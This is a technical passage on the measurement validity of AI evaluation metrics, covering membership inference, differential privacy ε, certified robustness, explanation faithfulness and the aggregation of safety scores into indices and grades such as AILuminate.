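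A flagged record may also belong to someone who was never in the training data. As with filters for harmful requests, precision falls when the cases being sought are rare. With a true-positive rate (TPR) of 1% and a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%, precision is 91% if half of the people an attacker considers are members, but only 9% if 1% are. Attackers must also choose their threshold without seeing the target model's results on its training data. Under that restriction, and with 10% members, the full attack's precision against the best-protected classifier averaged 71%.

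*Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) concludes that these attacks are weak threats under realistic conditions, and that using them as a privacy metric can overstate risk. Among other conditions, an attack must have a precision of at least 95% to count as a genuine threat, so that the person can't plausibly deny being in the data. That is strict for a risk metric, because an employer who is 71% sure that an applicant attended an HIV clinic could still refuse to hire them. Jebreel et al. also say that moderate precision doesn't eliminate the risk.

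### What ε bounds

Differential privacy limits leakage by adding random noise during training. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record, and let M be the training procedure. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding or removing one record can therefore multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ.

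This also limits membership inference. If S is the set of results that lead an attacker to call the record a member, the inequality becomes TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and ignoring δ, an attacker can identify at most 0.27% of members when ε is 1 and 5.5% when ε is 4. When ε is 8, this limit is above 100%. Applying the definition to the results that lead the attacker to say "not a member" gives a tighter limit, but an attacker could still identify up to 99.97% of members.

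A larger reported ε isn't evidence of a leak, though, because it can mean only that the developer proved a weaker guarantee. Any procedure that satisfies the definition with ε = 1 also satisfies it with ε = 8, and a procedure that ignored its data completely would satisfy it with any ε.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Privacy Variance*, measured how much leakage can differ at the same ε. They fine-tuned language models with different batch sizes, learning rates and numbers of training steps, adjusting the noise to keep ε fixed. In one dataset, the secrets were the genres of invented authors. At ε = 8, some versions of Llama 2 7B leaked more than 80% of these genres and others leaked very few. Both the average leakage and the spread between models rose with ε. A regulator who tests one model and finds it safe therefore can't assume that other models with the same or a smaller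 ε are safe.

Part of the explanation may be that the guarantee at ε covers single records. The researchers had quadrupled this dataset by paraphrasing it, so the same fact appeared in several records. If a fact appears in four records, the guarantee for removing all four uses 4ε, or 32 instead of 8. Leakage also depends on the data, and *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) warns that the same ε very likely means different vulnerability for different datasets.

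Even as bounds, ε values are comparable only at the same δ. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (2026) notes that a developer can report a smaller ε for the same guarantee by choosing a different δ. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) instead recommends a single number, based on Gaussian noise, that summarises the guarantee over all values of δ. This number is accurate for the usual way of training private models but can be loose for other methods.

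### Accuracy under attack and certified bounds

An attacker can sometimes make an image classifier mislabel an image by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Robust accuracy at distance r is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every change of size r or less. Testers can't try every possible change, so they run an attack that searches for one that causes a wrong label. The search can miss such a change, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

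A certified bound approaches the problem from the other side, with a mathematical proof that no change up to size r can alter the label. Some images may be safe even though nobody can prove it, so

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 unaltered images correctly. A weak attack changes the label of 150 of those, leaving 80% accuracy. A stronger attack, which searches longer from more starting points, changes 500 and leaves 45%. If a proof shows that no permitted alteration can change the label of 300 of the correctly labelled images, the robust accuracy is between 30% and 45%. The 80% figure is too high because the weak attack missed at least 350 images whose labels can be changed.

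A classifier can score better under one attack without being more robust. Many attacks use the gradient, which indicates how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. A developer can make the gradient useless, for instance by rounding pixel values before classification, without removing the changes that fool the classifier. Accuracy under a gradient-based attack then rises, but an attack that uses only the classifier's outputs may work as well as before.

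Certified accuracy can also rank two classifiers wrongly, because some proofs underestimate robustness more than others. One kind of proof starts from the margin, the gap between the correct label's score and the highest score among the other labels. If the margin is 2, and a change of size d can reduce it by at most 10d, no change smaller than 0.2 can alter the label. If the true limit were 4d, the label would be safe up to at least 0.5, but a proof using 10d would certify it only up to 0.2. A classifier is definitely more robust than another if its certified accuracy is higher than the other's accuracy under attack. If neither classifier meets this condition, these measurements don't show which is more robust.

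Another method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote on the label. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the winning label has probability p above one half, changing the image by a distance of less than σΦ⁻¹(p) cannot change the vote, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, that distance is about 0.64. The guarantee applies to the vote, not the original classifier, and holds only with a stated confidence because testers estimate p from a sample.

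All of these bounds depend on how the tester measures distance. A proof about small changes to every pixel doesn't cover a sticker on a road sign, which changes a few pixels a lot. For chatbots, the attack success rate under known attacks likewise gives only a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve. A certificate for a chatbot would first need a definition of the distance between two requests.

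### Explanations that change between runs

Explanation methods are meant to identify which parts of an input led to a model's decision. LIME, one of the most widely used, divides an image into regions and repeatedly hides a random selection of them. It then fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs and uses each region's coefficient as its importance. Because the selections are random, two runs on the same image can give different explanations. *Green LIME* (2025) calls this instability the most frequent criticism of the method.

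Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, tested explanations of a classifier of scanned invoices, budgets and forms. They measured how similarly repeated runs ranked the regions of a page. They also revealed the regions on a blank page, most important first, to compute an insertion score, which is higher if the classifier's confidence rises quickly.

| How LIME divides the page | Rank correlation between runs | Insertion score |
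|---|---|---|
| By colour and position (Quickshift) | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| By colour and position (SLIC) | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| Boxes around the text | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| A grid of 4 × 4 | 0.98 | 0.59 |

Quickshift and SLIC are standard segmentation methods for photographs. LIME explanations based on them are unstable partly because they divide the page into many regions, so LIME has to estimate more coefficients from the same number of samples. Using more samples made the explanations more consistent but took more computation. A fixed random seed would make LIME deterministic but not more accurate, just as setting a chatbot's temperature to zero makes its measured failure rate deterministic but not more accurate.

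Consistency alone isn't a good measure of quality either. The grid was slightly more consistent than the text boxes but had a lower insertion score. A single region covering the whole page would be perfectly consistent but wouldn't explain anything.

The choice of regions also affected what an auditor could find. The classifier sometimes relied on identification codes printed on the documents rather than their content. In a sample of 60 pages, LIME with text boxes ranked the code as the most important region on 15. With SLIC, the code was among the top five regions on only 5 of those 15 pages, and its average rank on the other 10 was about 39.

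### Faithfulness scores that disagree

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model behaves on a particular input. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine three established metrics and prove that any two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Two of the three are easy to compare. Let s be the model's probability for its predicted label, and let the explanation be a set of words:

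sufficiency = s(whole text) − s(only the chosen words)

comprehensiveness = s(whole text) − s(text without the chosen words)

A faithful explanation should have low sufficiency, because the chosen words are enough to produce the prediction, and high comprehensiveness, because the prediction depends on them.

For example, suppose a filter gives the text "poison mix bleach" a 90% probability of being harmful. The probability is 60% for "poison" alone, 30% for "mix" alone, 80% for "mix bleach" and 65% for "poison bleach".

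| Explanation | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| "poison" | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 | 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 |
| "mix" | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.90 − 0.65 = 0.25 |

"Poison" is the more faithful explanation by sufficiency, but "mix" is more faithful by comprehensiveness, even though neither calculation contains noise or error. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general idea of faithfulness doesn't settle such choices, so testers have to justify them by the explanation's purpose. In the United States, for example, lenders must state their principal reasons for refusing credit. An applicant who wants to know whether fixing one problem would change the decision needs a metric like comprehensiveness.

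Scores can also depend on what replaces the hidden parts of an input. Suppose a model's output is 3a + b, with a = 1 and b = 10. Replacing a with zero lowers the output by 3, while replacing b with zero lowers it by 10, so b looks more important. But adding noise to a moves the output three times as much as adding the same noise to b, so a looks more important. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove that, for linear models, the explanation methods that score best with zeros differ from those that score best with added noise. They also tested more than 15 methods on an image classifier using deletion, a metric that removes the most important pixels first, and found that the ranking changed greatly with the replacement.

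Rankings by insertion were more stable in the same research, but most of the score came from heavily masked images unlike the classifier's training data. A stable ranking may therefore be invalid. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends testing an explanation method with several metrics and reporting where they disagree. That is sensible for research, but a company choosing one method must still decide which kind of faithfulness its users need.

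| Metric | Same score for an unchanged system? | What it can validly measure | Does a better system score better? | Scale type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in selection rates | Yes, with the same applicants | How many people a gap affects | Not if levelling down counts as worse | Ratio, for the gap in rates |
| Ratio of selection rates | Yes, with the same applicants | One person's relative chance | Not if levelling down counts as worse | Ratio, for relative chance |
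| True-positive rate at a low false-positive rate | Only if the attack's random choices are fixed | Exposure to one attack | Not if a defence stops only that attack | Ratio, for the share of members identified |
| ε | Yes, for the same proof and δ | The greatest influence one record can have | Yes for the guarantee, but not always for leakage | Ratio for the exponent in the bound; not even ordinal for leakage |
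| Accuracy under attack | Only if the attack's random choices are fixed | An upper bound on robust accuracy | Not if a defence stops only that attack | Ratio, for the share of inputs that survive |
| Certified accuracy | Yes, unless the proof uses sampling | A lower bound on robust accuracy | Not if one proof is looser than another | Ratio, for the share of inputs proved safe |
| Rank correlation between LIME runs | Nearly, with enough runs | Consistency of explanations | No, since coarse regions can raise it | Ordinal |
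| Sufficiency and comprehensiveness | Yes, for a fixed explanation and replacement | One meaning of faithfulness each | Only for that meaning | Ratio, for the change in probability |

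## Combining several metrics into one risk score

A company that tests a chatbot for weapons advice, fraud and privacy leaks has three scores but only one decision to make, so it may want to average them. Even if each metric is good, the company must also put the scores in comparable units, justify the weights, and set a rule for how far a good result on one risk can make up for a bad result on another. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022), a proposal to rank models with voting rules, points out that a plain average assumes metrics of the same kind.

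Weights estimated from data need a justification too. Krisper describes a scheme that the Austrian employment office introduced in 2018 to estimate a person's risk of unemployment by adding up factors such as age, gender and education. The weights came from historical data, so the scheme rated women's job chances lower than men's. Equal weights can also mislead. If two of the three metrics measure nearly the same thing, an average counts that risk twice.

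### How normalisation reverses a ranking

Suppose system A scores 1 on one risk and 4 on another, while system B scores 4 and 1. Lower scores are safer. Both risks are on ratio scales but in different units, so a tester divides each score by a reference system's score on the same risk before averaging.

| | Arithmetic mean of A | Arithmetic mean of B | Geometric mean of A | Geometric mean of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
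| Divided by A's scores | 1 | 2.125 | 1 | 1 |
| Divided by B's scores | 2.125 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With A as the reference, B's scores become 4 and 0.25, and A looks more than twice as safe. With B as the reference, B looks more than twice as safe. The ranking reverses because the reference sets the weights. Dividing by A's scores makes one unit of the first risk count as much as four units of the second, while dividing by B's scores makes one unit of the second count as much as four units of the first.

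Fleming and Wallace (1986) discussed this mistake in computer speed tests in *How not to lie with statistics*, and recommended the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n scores. It works because the ratio of two systems' geometric means equals the geometric mean of their ratios (see the textbook note *Choosing the Right Mean*), so the reference cancels out.

The geometric mean can give a consistent result and still be a bad measure of risk. Suppose system A loses $1 million a year from one risk and $100 million from another, while system B loses $10 million from each. Both have a geometric mean of $10 million, although A loses $101 million in total and B loses $20 million. A system that scores 0 on any one risk also gets a geometric mean of 0, however badly it does on the others. Losses in dollars share a unit, so the tester can add them instead.

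With some normalisations, a system's score depends on which other systems are in the group. Min–max scaling, for example, turns the lowest score in the group into 0 and the highest into 1. Suppose chatbot P fails on 2% of weapons requests and 6% of fraud requests, and chatbot Q fails on 4% and 3%. If they are the only two in the group, their scaled scores both average 0.5. Adding a third chatbot with rates of 10% and 3% gives Q the lower risk score, 0.13 against 0.50. If the third chatbot has rates of 2% and 30% instead, P has the lower score, 0.06 against 0.50. Welsch notes in *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices* that new data can also change a minimum, maximum or average over time, which makes such indices unsuitable for tracking progress. Fixed reference values avoid that problem, but choosing them is always somewhat arbitrary.

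### Indices that survive a change of units

Ebert and Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful environmental indices*, worked out which formulas avoid such reversals. They call an index meaningful if no permissible transformation of the scores changes how it ranks two situations. They wrote about pollution, but the mathematics applies to any scores.

In an example from Welsch, Dutch sulphur pollution fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare between 1980 and 1985, while phosphorus pollution rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. The plain average of the two numbers fell from 258 to 255. Expressing phosphorus as the amount of nitrogen that would have the same effect makes its figures ten times as large, and the average then rises from 1,635 to 1,650. The geometric mean falls with either unit.

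The table below gives the general result for indices that change continuously and improve whenever any one score improves.

| What can change without losing information | Possible example | Meaningful indices |
|---|---|---|
| The zero and unit of each score, separately | Capability indexes from separate test suites | None |
| The zero of each score, but only one common unit | Resistance scores in logits from separate tests | Weighted sums |
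| The unit of each score, separately | Amounts of different pollutants | Weighted geometric means |
| Only one common unit | Losses in dollars | Weighted sums, weighted geometric means and many others |

Separate units lead to the geometric mean because a meaningful index must rank systems the same way whatever units are used. Suppose a system's index value stays the same when its first score doubles and its second halves. If no score is zero, changing the units can turn this system's scores into those of any other system, so the same changes must offset each other for every system. Only a weighted geometric mean has such constant percentage trade-offs.

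If the zeros can change separately too, even this is impossible. Suppose P is safer on the first score and Q on the second. By changing both zeros and both units, a tester can turn their scores into those of any other pair that splits in the same way. The index would therefore have to rank all such pairs by the same score, even when they barely differ on it and differ greatly on the other, so the other risk would have no effect on their ranking.

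Combining an interval scale with a ratio scale of unrelated units doesn't produce a meaningful index. Welsch gives the example of water quality indices that mix temperature with amounts of pollutants. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's Elo rating and its failure rate can't form a meaningful index on their own.

These results apply only when nothing fixes an exchange rate between the scores. Phosphorus and nitrogen both feed excessive plant growth in water, and a ton of phosphorus has about ten times the effect of a ton of nitrogen, so an index can give them weights of 10 and 1. If the unit for one of them changes, its weight changes to match, and the index still ranks any two situations in the same order. For an AI system, the exchange rate would be the harm per failure. Even when two failure rates are both shares of requests, adding them with equal weights assumes that a failure on weapons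 does as much harm as one on fraud, and that both kinds of request are equally common.

Welsch's argument that the geometric mean is relatively prudent holds for scores where higher is better, but not for pollution or failure rates. Welsch reasons that, under an arithmetic mean, improving one pollutant can make up for any deterioration in another. But if two failure rates are both 4% and one rises to 40%, the geometric mean returns to 4% once the other falls to 0.4%, while the arithmetic mean stays above 4% even if the other falls to zero. A developer who chose the geometric mean could therefore offset a tenfold rise in weapons failures with a tenfold fall in fraud failures.

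### Ranking rules and the third system

Testers can avoid units by using only the order of the systems on each metric. One popular rule is the mean win rate, which is the share of comparisons with other systems that a system wins, averaged across all metrics. Suppose three chatbots rank as follows on five hazards.

| | Hazards 1 to 3 | Hazards 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Safest | A | B |
| Second | B | C |
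| Third | C | A |

Without C, A wins three of its five comparisons and B wins two, so A ranks first. With C, A wins six of ten and B wins seven, so B ranks first. Nothing about A or B has changed, and C is worse than B on every hazard. B's developer could therefore overtake A just by entering a weak chatbot.

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, connect this weakness to the theory of elections, with models as candidates and tasks as voters. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule can accept every possible set of rankings of three or more candidates, always return a consistent ranking, and also meet three conditions:

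- If every voter prefers A to B, the result puts A ahead of B.
- The order of A and B in the result depends only on how each voter orders those two.
- No single voter decides every comparison.

The mean win rate violates the condition that only the votes on A and B should matter. Majority voting between each pair of systems satisfies all three conditions, but its results can be inconsistent. Suppose a chatbot has 2, 6 and 3 failures on three hazards, then 4, 4 and 4 after one update, and 1, 5 and 5 after a second (numbers from a pollution example by Welsch). Each update makes the chatbot worse on two of the three hazards, but the last version is better than the first on two.

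Arrow's theorem covers only rules that use rankings. It doesn't apply to an average of scores, which also uses the size of the gaps between models, but that makes the average depend on the units of the scores. Zhang and Hardt therefore tested both kinds of benchmark, seven that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. They measured diversity by how much the tasks disagree about the order of models, and sensitivity by how far irrelevant changes can move models in the final ranking. One such change replaces some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on that task without changing their expected order, so the task has less weight in the average.

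More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive to irrelevant changes. None balanced diversity and stability better than the straight line between a benchmark that repeats one task and one that ranks models at random. Sensitivity here means the largest shift that irrelevant changes could cause, so the result doesn't show how much rankings move in ordinary use.

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) examines when a consistent ranking is possible, using results for 23 language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, with several metrics of accuracy and efficiency. When the researchers searched for inconsistent majorities, they found them in 51 subjects. They also searched for models whose inclusion reversed the order of two others, and found them in 44. But over all the combinations of models, metrics and subjects they tested, majority voting gave a consistent ranking 94% of the time,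 compared with 67% for random rankings.

The 94% is probably too optimistic for risk scores, because most of the metrics were near-identical versions of accuracy. With one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, the figure fell to 81%. Fairness, privacy and robustness are likely to conflict in a similar way. When there is no consistent ranking, *Beyond Arrow* recommends looking for a system that beats each of the others on a majority of metrics and, if there is none, reporting a shortlist, which is the smallest group in which every member beats every system outside it. Of 80 datasets from another collection, OpenML, 40 gave a full ranking, 21 gave only a winner and 18 gave a shortlist.

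One advantage of the mean win rate is that it can be harder to rig than the arithmetic mean. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculated how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train on to take first place. On a benchmark with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median was 22 tasks under the mean win rate and 13 under the arithmetic mean. A huge gain on one task can raise the arithmetic mean a lot, but the win rate on that task stops rising once the model beats every rival. The calculation keeps the set of competing models fixed, so it doesn't cover a developer who enters extra ones.

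### Coherent risk measures

Financial risk measures summarise a range of possible losses in one number. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath, 1999) proposes four axioms for these measures. Let X and Y be uncertain losses in dollars, and let ρ be the measure, with higher values meaning more risk.

- Monotonicity: if X is never larger than Y, whatever happens, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y).
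- Translation invariance: adding a certain loss c adds exactly that amount, so ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every loss by a positive number k multiplies the risk by k, so ρ(kX) = kρ(X).
- Subadditivity: combining two losses creates no additional risk, so ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y).

Value-at-risk, a widely used measure, is not subadditive. At the 95% level, it is the smallest amount that losses have at most a 5% chance of exceeding. Suppose each of two AI services has a 4% chance of causing a $10 million loss in a year, independently of the other, and otherwise causes none. The value-at-risk of each service is zero, because 4% is less than 5%. But the chance that at least one of them causes a loss is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8%, so their combined value-at-risk is $10 million. A company could therefore meet a limit on value-at-risk by assessing the two services separately.

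Value-at-risk also doesn't measure how bad the rare losses are. If each service could lose $10 billion instead, its value-at-risk would still be zero. Similarly, the 95% quantile of harm scores in *Beyond Average Safety* doesn't measure how harmful the worst 5% of replies are.

Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, satisfies all four axioms. For one service, those cases are the 4% with a $10 million loss and another 1% with no loss, so expected shortfall is $8 million. For both services together it is about $10.3 million, less than the $16 million total of their separate values.

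The axioms don't determine which measure to use, since the expected loss and the largest possible loss both satisfy them. If one service is certain to lose $1 million and another has a 1% chance of losing $50 million, the second has half the expected loss but 50 times the largest loss. Positive homogeneity is debatable for catastrophes, because a loss twice as large may be more than twice as bad if it leaves nobody able to recover. The axioms also apply only to losses measured in a common unit, which severity grades don't have.

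### The AILuminate grade

MLCommons, an industry consortium, grades the safety of chatbots with a benchmark called AILuminate. The benchmark sends prompts from 12 hazard categories to a chatbot, and automated judges label each reply as violating the benchmark's rules or not. MLCommons converts the share of violating replies, called the violation rate, into one of five grades. In version 1.0, released in December 2024, the top grade has a fixed limit on the violation rate, and the other grades depend on a reference violation rate.

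| Grade | Rule | Range if the reference's rate is 2% | Range if the reference's rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times the reference | 0.1% to 1% | 0.1% to 0.5% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference | 1% to 3% | 0.5% to 1.5% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference | 3% to 6% | 1.5% to 3% |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference | Above 6% | Above 3% |

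Converting violation rates to grades turns a ratio scale into an ordinal one. With a reference rate of 2%, chatbots that violate the rules in 1.1% and 2.9% of replies both get "Good", although the second breaks them 2.6 times as often. A chatbot at 3.1% gets "Fair", even though its rate is much closer to 2.9% than 1.1% is. The yes-or-no labels behind the rates don't record severity, so a chatbot with a high grade may still give a few extremely dangerous answers.

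If safer reference models lowered the reference rate from 2% to 1%, a chatbot with a 2% violation rate would drop from "Good" to "Fair" without having changed. A relative grade can be useful because it shows how a system compares with what other developers have achieved. But "Good" then means the system is roughly as safe as the reference, not that its risk is acceptable. Readers can compare grades from different editions only if the reference is the same or they can also see the violation rates.

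A perfectly safe chatbot can exceed the fixed limit for "Excellent" because of judging errors. If the judges wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless replies, its measured violation rate will be about 0.5%, which is too high for the top grade.

### Worst cases, separate limits and profiles

An alternative to averaging is to give each system its worst score on any risk, so that good results on fraud can't hide bad ones on weapons. The tester still needs comparable units to decide which score is the worst. The rule is monotonic but not strictly monotonic, because improving on any risk other than the worst leaves the score unchanged. It also exaggerates risk when tests are short. If a chatbot's true failure rate is 2% on each of 12 risks, and the testers send 100 requests per risk, the highest of the 12 measured rates will be about 4.5% on average.

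Setting a separate limit for each risk avoids the need for common units and weights. It requires only that each metric rank systems correctly and that someone justify each limit. The EU's Code of Practice partly takes this approach by having developers define tiers for each systemic risk. But more limits make a false alarm more likely. If a safe system has a 5% chance of failing each of 12 independent tests, it will fail at least one of them 46% of the time. Separate limits also don't rank the systems that pass, and a system can pass while coming close to every limit.

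A third approach is to publish all the scores as a profile. If one system does at least as well as another on every metric and better on one, it ranks higher under any positive weights. The Code's rule for "similarly safe" models uses this idea. Such cases become rarer as metrics are added. With 12 unrelated metrics, one of two equally good systems would beat the other on all of them about once in 2,000 comparisons.

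When neither system is better on every metric, testers can report the weight at which their ranking changes. For chatbots A and B, whose harmful answers were about weapons and fraud, the ranking changes when one weapons answer is as bad as about 4.3 fraud answers. Readers then only have to judge whether a weapons answer is more or less than 4.3 times as bad as a fraud answer, which is much easier than agreeing on an exact weight.

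When there are many metrics, Welsch suggests calculating a set of indices with different normalisations and formulas, and reporting how many of them show an improvement. He describes the result as a sort of likelihood that things have improved, but it isn't a probability, because anyone can change it by adding more indices of one kind. It would be more convincing if very different indices all agreed.

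### What readers need from a summary

Piorkowski and colleagues expect summary scores to be popular despite these problems. They ask that a summary have the same properties as a single metric and also be understandable, explainable and context-aware. An understandable summary makes sense to the person using it, which may require explaining which values are good or bad. They warn that caveats tend to get lost, as when journalists report that a candidate is "beating" a rival even though the gap is within the poll's margin of error.

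An explainable summary shows how it was calculated and how much each metric contributed. Weighted sums do this easily, since each contribution is a score times its weight. The mean win rate does it poorly, because each metric's contribution depends on which other systems are in the comparison.

A context-aware summary must give more weight to the risks that matter in a particular use. Piorkowski and colleagues note that fairness towards people is irrelevant for a model that predicts manufacturing defects, and that attacks may matter less for a model behind a company firewall. But if every user chooses different weights, the summaries are no longer comparable. Piorkowski and colleagues treat the conflict between customisation and standardisation as an open question.

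Testers can reduce the conflict by standardising the profile and leaving the weights to the user. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) describes benchmarks in which each model has a fixed list of average losses, one for each criterion, and a user combines them with weights from a permitted set. A hospital and a bank could then start from the same measurements and reach different totals, and anyone could check whether they disagree about the system or only about the weights. This works for criteria that both need, but if the hospital also needs a medical advice test that nobody ran on the bank's system, changing the weights cannot supply the missing score.
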